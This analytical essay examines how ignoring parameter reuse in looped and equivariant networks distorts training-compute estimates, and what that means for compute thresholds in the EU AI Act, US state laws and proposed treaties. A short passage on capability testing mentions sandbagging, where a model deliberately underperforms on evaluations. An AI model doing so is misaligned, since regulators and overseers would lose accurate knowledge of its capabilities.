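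These bands describe errors that could go in either direction. Across hundreds of models, such errors largely cancel, and Epoch AI says its trend assumes unbiased estimates. Ignoring reuse almost always makes an estimate too low, so averaging doesn't remove the error. The bands may also be too narrow to include the correct figure. For UMA-L, the widest band around the 6ND estimate ends at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while a proper count gives 2.1 × 10^22.

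### Turning an error into years

When compute grows at a steady rate, an error in an estimate is equivalent to a delay. If the estimates are too low by a factor of k, and compute grows 4.4 times a year, the forecast date for crossing a threshold is too late by

years = log(k) / log(4.4)

| Estimate too low by a factor of | Delay in years | A model with an error of about this size under 6ND |
|---|---|---|
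| 2 | 0.5 | A language model that runs all its layers twice |
| 4 | 0.9 | Ouro 2.6B |
| 7 | 1.3 | Huginn |
| 20 | 2.0 | GemNet-OC |
| 45 | 2.6 | UMA-L |

The delay grows slowly, with the logarithm of the error. The exact growth rate of training compute makes little difference. At 5.2 times a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, an error of a factor of 20 would still mean a delay of 1.8 years.

An error in a compute estimate shifts a forecast by more time in a field where compute grows slowly. On Epoch AI's figures, training compute rose from 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP for AlphaFold 2 in 2020 to 4.1 × 10^22 for AlphaFold 3 in 2024, about 2.1 times a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of four would shift a forecast by nearly two years, and a factor of 20 by about four. Two models are thin evidence for a trend, but they show that the general growth rate can't be assumed to hold in every field.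 Over almost the same period, compute for the ESM series of protein language models grew about 4.6 times a year, from 5.1 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Where the error shows

The main trend in training compute is fairly reliable, because language models lead it. More than twenty models on Epoch AI's list took 10^25 FLOP or more to train, and all of them process language, some along with images or sound. Developers haven't disclosed every design, but the 6ND formula suits ordinary transformers. The bigger problem in estimating compute for these models is secrecy about parameters, data and chips.

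Epoch AI counts connections, which makes the trend more reliable than if it had estimated the early models' compute from only their parameters and the number of training images. Many of the leading models of the early 2010s were convolutional networks, for which the simpler estimate can be a hundred times too low, while it would be about right for recent transformers. On a line drawn between the two ends of a 13-year period, an error of a factor of 100 at the start would raise the apparent growth from 4.4 to about 6.3 times a year.

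In materials science, how compute is estimated could change a forecast by years. Suppose the training compute of potentials like UMA-L, from 2025, grew at the general rate of 4.4 times a year. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 2029 starting from 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, but would appear to reach it in about 2032 starting from the 6ND estimate. For a single model near a threshold, the error puts the model on the wrong side, as happens with the smaller Ouro model at 10^23 FLOP.

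Looping could also affect the main trend if leading developers adopted it without saying so. If the largest new models ran all their layers four times and outsiders kept using 6ND, the estimates would be about four times too low, which would hide nearly a year of growth.

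## What the laws count, and how they treat parameter reuse

An error in a compute estimate that shifts a forecast by a year can also decide whether a law applies to a model. Whether it does depends partly on how close the model is to the threshold and which kinds of model the law covers. Most laws with a compute threshold cover only models that can do many tasks, so they exclude most networks that simulate atoms or proteins, regardless of their training compute.

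### Two thresholds in the EU

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models and puts extra duties on the most capable of them. The Act itself sets the threshold for these duties at 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the article as it stood on 27 July 2026. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk.

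The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold. The Act defines general-purpose models only broadly, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion" that developers can check. A model meets it if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

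The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the typical compute for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It took the billion-parameter figure from recital 98, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. The draft guidelines had used 10^22, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the number because the draft's examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

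A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, called a provider, must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models can skip most of the documentation. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack.

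Governments and experts pressed the Commission to change the higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi found in April that it had not committed to an update. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that applied from 27 July 2026, left the 10^25 figure alone. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the same week, still gives 10^23 as the lower threshold. (It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the document itself has the date 18 July 2025.)

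The main change in 2026 was that, on 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How the Commission counts operations

In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30 percent. It describes two methods. One is the chip-time formula, and the other multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in one forward and backward pass, which includes the operations on reused parameters each time they run.

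The annex gives the 6ND rule, which the Commission writes as 6PD, only as an approximation for "some dense large language models based on the transformer architecture". It doesn't mention loops or shared parameters, so only the word "some" suggests that the rule might not apply to a looped model such as Ouro. A developer could easily think that it does apply, since Ouro is a dense transformer language model and is "large" by the annex's definition.

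The 30 percent limit is a better safeguard. It allows a developer to use 6ND only if the reuse factor is no more than about 1.3 and nothing else is missing from the count. For the smaller Ouro model, 6ND underestimates compute by a factor of between five and six. Even Schwethelm and colleagues' model with two loops has a reuse factor of 1.7, which is outside the limit.

Under the annex, every operation counts equally, whatever the number format, so a 16-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. Providers can also leave out operations that a program repeats to save memory. If Huginn's program recomputed its eight trained loops for this reason, its developers wouldn't have to count the repeated operations.

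It is less clear how to treat loops without a backward pass. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Huginn ran its loop about 32 times per token but carried gradients through only the last eight. Those eight loops and the layers outside the loop took

6 × (2 + 8 × 1.5) billion × 795 billion = 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The other 24 loops, which ran without gradients, took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and bring the total to 1.2 × 10^23. Huginn is therefore above the threshold only if those loops count. They probably do, because the annex's general formula includes every operation in the forward pass, and the last eight loops need the results of the first 24.

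For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission uses a broader total that includes the compute a provider spent generating private training data. If a provider generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model was trained on.

### Problems with chip time

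The annex's chip-time formula uses "GPU utilisation" without specifying which of the term's several meanings applies. The European Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation in both of its worked examples of the formula.

That assumption would put UMA-L at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, above the lower threshold, instead of 2.1 × 10^22. This estimate is too high because the model's chips probably ran at about 8 percent of their peak speed.

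One of the worked examples may have a similar problem. It estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100 chip-hours. 6ND would give the same result only if the model had been trained on about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. The chips may have run well below 50 percent utilisation, or spent part of the time on other work.

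Providers make these estimates themselves. When they notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, they must give the figure to two significant digits and describe how they calculated it. Because of the 30 percent margin, a model with an estimate of 7.7 × 10^24 could have taken 10^25. In November 2026, several civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked the EU to develop its own means of checking providers' compute claims. They pointed out in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

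### The wrong test for long texts

The annex limits 6ND to "large" models. Footnote 13 defines a dense transformer as large if its number of parameters is far greater than one-twelfth of the input length in tokens. The European Commission writes that this makes the compute for attention negligible. It cites a "footnote 16" in support, but the last footnote is number 14, which cites Kaplan and colleagues' paper on scaling laws.

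"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al.) tests whether attention's extra operations are small by comparing a twelfth of the text length with the model's width, not with its number of parameters. Width is the right quantity because attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the operations that 6ND counts, where n is the text length and d is the width.

The two tests give very different results for long texts. If a developer trained a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096) entirely on texts of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth of the text length would be 10,923, more than twice the model's width.

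| Test | Model's figure | Compared with 10,923 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote 13: parameters | 8 billion | 730,000 times larger | Attention is negligible |
| Kaplan and colleagues: width | 4,096 | Less than half | Attention is not negligible |

By the formula, attention would add about 270 percent to the 6ND estimate. If the developer used a trillion tokens of such text, 6ND would give 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but the true figure would be about 1.8 × 10^23. The model would pass the test in footnote 13, and the approximation would then wrongly place it below the 10^23 threshold.

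Developers rarely train only on such long texts, but researchers apply 6ND to long-context models. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses it for versions of Llama 2 that accept longer texts than the original.

As written, footnote 13 excludes practically no language model. The smallest model in Kaplan and colleagues' study had 768 parameters and read texts of 1,024 tokens. A twelfth of 1,024 is about 85, and even this model had nine times that many parameters.

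Replacing "number of parameters" with "width" would correct the mistake, but the width would still have to be much larger than n/12, where n is the text length in tokens. When the width equals n/12, attention takes as much compute as everything included in 6ND. To keep the error from attention within 30 percent, the text length can be at most 3.6 times the width, or about 14,700 tokens for a width of 4,096 and 59,000 for a width of 16,384.

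### Contesting a classification

A provider can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP doesn't have high-impact capabilities. This could help the developer of a looped model that performs less well than ordinary models trained with the same compute. The European Commission advises providers to support this argument with test results and with details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples.

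The provider has to supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission reviews it. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### Adding loops to someone else's model

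A company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The law firm Slaughter and May explains this Commission test in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

If the original and the modified model have the same architecture, ignoring reuse makes both compute figures too low by the same factor, so their ratio is still right. The ratio is wrong if the modification adds loops. Suppose a developer trained an ordinary model on 10 trillion tokens, and another company made it run all its layers four times and trained it on one trillion more. The modification took 10 percent of the original compute by 6ND, but 40 percent counting the loops, which would make the company a provider.

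Some companies can't find out how much compute the original model took, so they compare their own compute with a fixed amount, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk. Ignoring reuse then lowers only the company's figure, which always favours the company.

### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists it as revoked.

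The biological threshold is a rare case of a government setting a low limit for a scientific field, and some models in that field reuse their parameters heavily. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP. A similar model with 34 times as much compute would have crossed the threshold, but the estimate from 6ND, the rule for language models, would have been about 5 × 10^19 FLOP with residues as the input unit. Because the order gave no method for counting operations, a company could have used 6ND and concluded that a model above the threshold was below it by a factor of 2,000.

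California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the best-known American law with a compute threshold. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers a model only if it was trained on a broad dataset, took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, was designed for general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

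The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 sets its threshold in operations rather than parameters, so reuse should count. But the law has no equivalent of the EU's annex, and developers could reasonably disagree about details. If a training run needed 8 × 10^25 operations and the program repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips would perform 1.07 × 10^26 operations. The model would cross the threshold only if the repeated operations counted.

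An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same number along with a cost threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its main test was more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Cost depends on chip time, so it reflects utilisation as well as the number of operations. A network that runs at 8 percent of peak speed, like UMA-L, costs five times as much per operation as one that runs at 40 percent. The cost threshold wouldn't have brought more scientific models under the bill, because a model had to meet both thresholds.

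New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed added a $100 million cost threshold, as SB 1047 had. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

### Lower thresholds in proposed treaties

Some proposals for international agreements on AI have much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify an amount of training compute. Those four, all from 2025, are by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

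| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

Only Scher and colleagues go as low as 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At that level, the counting method starts to matter for today's interatomic potentials, because the largest fully trained ones took about that much compute.

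Scher and colleagues would also monitor computing facilities with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. An inspector could apply a hardware limit without estimating operations or knowing what kind of network the chips were training. Miotti and colleagues similarly set limits in FLOP/s as well as FLOP, as does Aguirre.

### Three models under each rule

The table below applies these rules to UMA-L, the smaller Ouro model and AlphaFold 2. For each model, it uses the plain 6ND estimate and the best available estimate. The latter comes from counting parameter uses for UMA-L and Ouro, and from Epoch AI for AlphaFold 2. Where the two estimates lead to different answers, the table gives both.

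| | UMA-L | Ouro 1.4B | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND estimate (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^20 | 6.5 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Best estimate (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| EU, general-purpose: 10^23 and type of output | No | 6ND: no. Best estimate: yes | No |
| EU, systemic risk: 10^25 | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked): 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequences | No | No | No |
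| California and New York: 10^26 | No | No | No |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring: 10^22 | 6ND: no. Best estimate: yes | Yes | No |
| Scher and colleagues, ban: 10^24 | No | No | No |

Ouro generates text, so it meets the EU's criterion if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, which it did only if the loops are counted. The 10^22 threshold in the Commission's draft would have avoided this problem, since even the 6ND estimate, which leaves out the loops, is above it.

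But the criterion is only an indication. The European Commission accepts that a model below 10^23 FLOP may, exceptionally, be general-purpose, and that one above it may not be. Recital 98 also supports classifying Ouro as general-purpose, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of self-supervised training as general. Ouro's developers would have duties as providers only if they supplied the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity.

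UMA-L is outside the EU's rules mainly because it can't generate language, images or video. The Commission's examples of models out of scope include one trained only to model "weather patterns or physical systems" with 10^24 FLOP, about 50 times as much as UMA-L. UMA-L would therefore not be a general-purpose model even if it had used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure that resulted from the earlier mistake with chip time.

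The presumption of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models, so an interatomic potential that could only simulate atoms would be outside the Act's rules for such models even if it were trained with 10^26 FLOP. The Commission also doesn't consider a speech transcription model general-purpose, even though it generates text and may have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, because it does only one narrow task.

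California's definition is slightly more open to argument, because UMA-L was trained on five datasets covering several branches of chemistry, which someone might call a broad dataset and a wide range of tasks. This makes no practical difference at present, since UMA-L would need nearly 5,000 times its training compute to reach 10^26 operations. Ouro would need about 280 times its own.

Assuming that Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement covered scientific models, the way UMA-L's training compute is counted would determine whether it exceeded the monitoring threshold. The 6ND estimate is one-twentieth of the threshold, while the best estimate is twice the threshold. Even the lower count of 30 uses per atom gives 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still above the threshold. But Meta trained UMA-L on 128 H100s, eight times the hardware limit, so inspectors would have been monitoring the chips regardless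 of the compute count.

AlphaFold 2 is below every compute threshold by either estimate. The 128 processor cores that trained it had about the same peak speed as eight H100s, which is also below the hardware limit. Of these rules, only the revoked executive order might have set a lower threshold for AlphaFold 2. If its training data counted as mainly biological sequences, the threshold would have been 10^23 operations instead of 10^26. The lower threshold is about 33 times AlphaFold 2's actual compute, and the higher one is about 33,000 times.

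## The case for and against a threshold in FLOP

The usual case for a FLOP threshold is that regulators can measure training compute, that more compute tends to produce more capable models, and that more capable models tend to pose more risk. If all three claims are roughly true, training compute is a sensible way to choose which models to examine first. Heim and Koessler defend this modest conclusion. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Parameter reuse complicates all three claims, but especially the claim about measurement.

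### Measuring the operations

Developers can calculate training compute with little effort, usually before training starts, and the result is a single number. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check it from records of chip use without seeing the model's design. Even Hooker sees advantages in FLOP as a unit, because the number of operations is the same whichever chips perform them.

Heim and Koessler also write that the exact counting method isn't critical, because the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for ordinary language models, but for UMA-L, Meta's largest interatomic potential, 6ND is off by a factor of 45, which equals nearly three years of such growth.

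The problem with parameter reuse comes from the shortcut formula for estimating compute. A proper count of operations includes every use of a parameter, so it needs no special rule for reuse.

Counting operations also settles whether a law should include the compute for all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model or only for the active ones. Hooker, who raised the question, recommended including all of it. The two operation counts are the same, because each expert does arithmetic only on the tokens it receives.

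Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who cuts compute gets a less capable model. This is less true of equivariant networks. For example, Passaro and Zitnick's method cut one network's compute about tenfold without changing what it could represent. Heim and Koessler would count this as a gain in efficiency rather than evasion.

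Checks by cloud providers are also less informative for these networks. A provider's records show how long the chips ran, but an inspector who assumed a language model's utilisation would overestimate UMA-L's compute four- to sixfold. To correct the estimate, the inspector would have to look at the architecture, which such checks are supposed to keep private.

### Compute and capability

The second claim rests on scaling laws. Heim and Koessler acknowledge exceptions, including tasks on which larger models did worse and abilities that seemed to appear suddenly.

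Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and performance is changing too fast for a fixed threshold. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the average of the best daily scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B also easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

These comparisons are in parameters, so they exaggerate the case against a threshold in FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by 6ND took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024), which also opposes FLOP thresholds, lists 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B, about five times as much. Some of the improvement on the leaderboard probably also came from training small models on more data, which raises FLOP but not the parameter count.

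Gupta and colleagues make a similar comparison between two models that outline objects in images. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is good evidence against a threshold based on parameter count, but it doesn't show which model took more compute to train.

Their evidence on image classifiers is more relevant. In less than a year, accuracy on a standard test rose from 81.8 to 84.4 percent while the operations per image fell by 42 percent. (The count covers a forward pass, so training compute fell by as much only if the developers trained on the same number of images.)

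Hooker also warns that a new architecture could make existing thresholds irrelevant. Looped language models are a partial test of this. Schwethelm and colleagues trained one that needed about 1.7 times as much compute as the ordinary model it matched, a small difference next to the tenfold gap between the EU's and California's thresholds. Differences between interatomic potentials can be far larger, but neither law covers those models. Reuse therefore hasn't made compute unrelated to capability for the models the laws cover, though small looped models can't show what a new architecture would do at a much larger scale.

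### Compute spent after the main training run

Reasoning models are a bigger problem for the second claim. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Hooker had warned in her essay two months earlier that thresholds ignore compute used to produce answers, for example by generating many and choosing the best.

Heim and Koessler cited an estimate that improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still advised counting only the main run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute. Regulators could allow for later improvements by building a margin of about a factor of ten into the threshold.

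Heim's later work is more cautious. In a 2025 study, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, accept that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training stages after pre-training, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they probably wouldn't have predicted a year earlier. They recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to changing the final model's parameters, including those later stages. They would still exclude the compute used to answer users.

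Erben and colleagues also describe how thresholds could fail completely if developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them with additional training that takes little compute. In one experiment they cite, extra training that took about 2 percent of the original compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 45 to 68 percent. If dangerous abilities could be added with as little compute, lowering the threshold would cover many harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025.

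*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which Transformer published the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and perhaps the compute used to generate answers. It also suggests covering any model as capable as those above the threshold.

Ansari, writing in September 2026, is closer to Hooker and thinks training compute does not determine capability in the most advanced models. In a hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or samples many answers. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for a first screening, but wants governments to add rules on how companies run their models.

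Some looped models can also use extra compute after training. Huginn works at many depths, so a user can run more loops on a hard question, and the count of training compute doesn't include those extra loops. A hundredfold effect like the one in Ansari's example would matter far more to a law on language models than an estimate that missed two to four training loops.

### Capability and risk

The third claim is the weakest. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the danger also depends on who wants to misuse a model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can cope. In Hooker's example, a threshold treats two models trained with equal compute alike, even though only one has had safety training. Models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP also cause known harms, such as producing toxic text and leaking private training data.

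Transformer agrees that compute thresholds are unsuitable for many present harms, such as racial bias, but says they are meant for abilities that models might soon gain, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. Those abilities would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

Parameter reuse makes it hard to apply the link between compute and risk across fields. When a network repeats a calculation for an atom's thirtieth neighbour, those operations count as much as operations used to learn from text, but they don't help the network write malicious software. Equal FLOP in chemistry and language therefore doesn't imply equal danger. The laws mostly avoid this problem by covering only general-purpose models, so the link has to hold only within that group.

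### The threshold as a filter

Heim and Koessler want a threshold to trigger notification, testing and some temporary precautions, but they don't claim that every model above it is dangerous. Any further duties for the developer would depend on the test results. They compare this approach with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which assesses ecological risk in detail only after a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. They also argue that a cruder measure should trigger lighter duties.

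Without such a filter, regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. Transformer argues that this would waste time on most models and that many start-ups couldn't afford it.

If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model because it is below the threshold is a more serious mistake, and ignoring parameter reuse leads to this mistake by making compute estimates too low. A regulator who doesn't know a model's architecture would do better to start with an estimate that is probably too high, such as one based on chip time at typical utilisation, and let the developer correct it.

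Hooker argues that a filter is useful only if the threshold is set at the right level, and that no government had justified its choice. A threshold can be so low that it covers more models than regulators can examine, or so high that it covers almost none. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports thresholds as a first filter, but its median projections are that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028.

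Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year, and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In reply to Hooker, they point out that the threshold doesn't have to catch every risky model, because the European Commission can also designate models below it.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker worked, also recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes prepared *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) at Newsom's request. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises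 governments to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number.

A moving threshold doesn't correct for parameter reuse. If regulators ranked models by 6ND, looped models would rank too low every year. An accurate count could also matter without a threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk under existing law.

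### Separate thresholds for separate fields

Fields differ widely in how much compute their models need, so one option is to give each field its own threshold. The revoked executive order did this for biology, with a threshold of 10^23 operations. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein language model, had exceeded it about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. Developers could also have easily avoided this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of their training data, since the general threshold of 10^26 would then have applied.

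Heim and Koessler would first ask whether more compute reliably makes a field's models riskier, and then how many developers a threshold would cover. They are unsure that either consideration supports a threshold for biological models. Research on scaling laws for specialised biological tools is sparse. These tools also need only about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many laboratories could exceed a threshold set low enough to matter.

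A threshold specific to one field can allow for high reuse, but only if developers still count operations properly. Adjusting the threshold to offset the error in 6ND isn't enough, because reuse factors differ between models in the same field. They range from about 1 to 37 among the interatomic potentials that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured. Protein models vary even more, because some are ordinary transformers and others resemble AlphaFold 2, for which 6ND is about 2,000 times too low. Low thresholds for scientific fields therefore need more careful counting than general thresholds do.

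### Effective compute

A model's effective compute is the training compute that an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. If matching a new model with GPT-4's methods would have taken ten times GPT-4's training compute, the new model's effective compute would be ten times GPT-4's.

In principle, effective compute handles reuse well because it depends on the result of training rather than on how often the network used each parameter. For Schwethelm and colleagues' looped model, effective compute would be about 58 percent of actual compute on the same training text.

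The conversion is much harder when two architectures improve at different rates, as some interatomic potentials do. A regulator would have to choose the reference network, the task and the compute budget. Interatomic potentials and language models also have no shared test for comparing them.

Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure performance, developers can't know the result before training, and publishing it could reveal a company's technical progress. They consider it more useful inside companies, which can compare their own models under the same conditions.

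### Limits on parameters or data

Parameters are easy to count, but a limit on them would not account for reuse. UMA-M stores 1.4 billion parameters and UMA-L stores 700 million, so a limit of one billion would cover UMA-M but not UMA-L, even though UMA-L took about ten times as much compute to train as UMA-M. A developer could also stay under the limit by running a small set of layers more times. Heim and Koessler add that pruning, which removes parameters after training, can shrink a model without making it much less capable.

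A limit on data has the same weakness and also requires a standard unit of measurement. Combining it with a limit on parameters wouldn't help, because models with equal parameters and equal data can still differ widely in compute.

Gupta and colleagues want regulators to consider the content of training data as well as its quantity, since a small model trained on the right data can be very capable in a narrow and risky area. Checking the content could identify a model trained on dangerous biological data, whatever its architecture. This would help regulators look for specific risks, but it can't replace a compute estimate.

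### Testing capabilities directly

Capability tests avoid the reuse problem, because a test of whether a model can find software vulnerabilities measures that ability whether or not the model reuses its layers. Such tests also measure something closer to the risks regulators care about. But a regulator can't run them before training, and a poor score may mean only that the testers used the wrong prompts. Developers could also train a model to underperform on the tests, or the model might deliberately underperform without such training. Researchers call both sandbagging.

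Erben and colleagues suggest combining varied tests into one score, which would be harder to manipulate than a single test. They also propose using test results to check compute reports. If a model did unusually well for its reported compute, regulators would investigate. This could reveal a looped model whose developer had estimated its compute with 6ND, since the model would appear to get good results from very little compute. The same check wouldn't work for UMA-L without separate chemistry tests and a record of how much compute similar networks need.

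### Reporting two estimates and taking the mean

Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of the parameter-based and chip-time estimates, which works well when the two are close. Large errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel, which makes the method seem more reliable than it is.

The table uses UMA-L to show what can go wrong. It pairs different versions of the model's two compute estimates and compares the mean of each pair with the best available figure, 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The 8 percent utilisation was derived from that figure, so the table can show how errors combine but not whether the figure is right.

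| Parameter-based estimate (FLOP) | Chip-time estimate (FLOP) | Geometric mean (FLOP) | Compared with the best figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND: 4.8 × 10^20 | 40% utilisation: 1.1 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 3 times too low |
| 6ND: 4.8 × 10^20 | 8% utilisation: 2.1 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 7 times too low |
| 6ND: 4.8 × 10^20 | Utilisation calculated from 6ND: 4.8 × 10^20 | 4.8 × 10^20 | 45 times too low |
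| 45 uses per atom: 2.1 × 10^22 | 40% utilisation: 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^22 | 2.3 times too high |
| 45 uses per atom: 2.1 × 10^22 | 8% utilisation: 2.1 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^22 | The same |

When the average includes 6ND, improving the chip-time estimate makes the average less accurate, as the first two rows show. Both averages are below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP that Scher and colleagues proposed, although the best figure is above it.

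An annex to the study by Erben and colleagues recommends the harmonic mean instead of the geometric mean. The choice makes almost no difference for two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, the average gap they found. But the harmonic mean is always less than twice the lower estimate. The harmonic mean of the estimates from 6ND and from chip time at 40 percent utilisation is 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, more than 20 times too low.

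Requiring two estimates is still useful, because a gap of more than tenfold, as in the first row, gives a regulator reason to check the architecture. But in the third row, the estimates match because both come from 6ND, so comparing them reveals no problem.

The check can also miss a smaller error. For the smaller Ouro model, 6ND gives 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while counting the loops gives 3.6 × 10^23. If the chip-time estimate matched the higher figure, it would differ from the 6ND estimate by less than a factor of ten, so the check wouldn't flag it. The geometric mean of the two estimates would be 1.5 × 10^23, which is above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 but less than half the correct count.

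The most reliable fix is to correct the parameter-based estimate before averaging. Erben and colleagues already ask developers to keep records of the model's architecture, including how it uses its parameters, and a regulator could calculate the reuse factor from those records.
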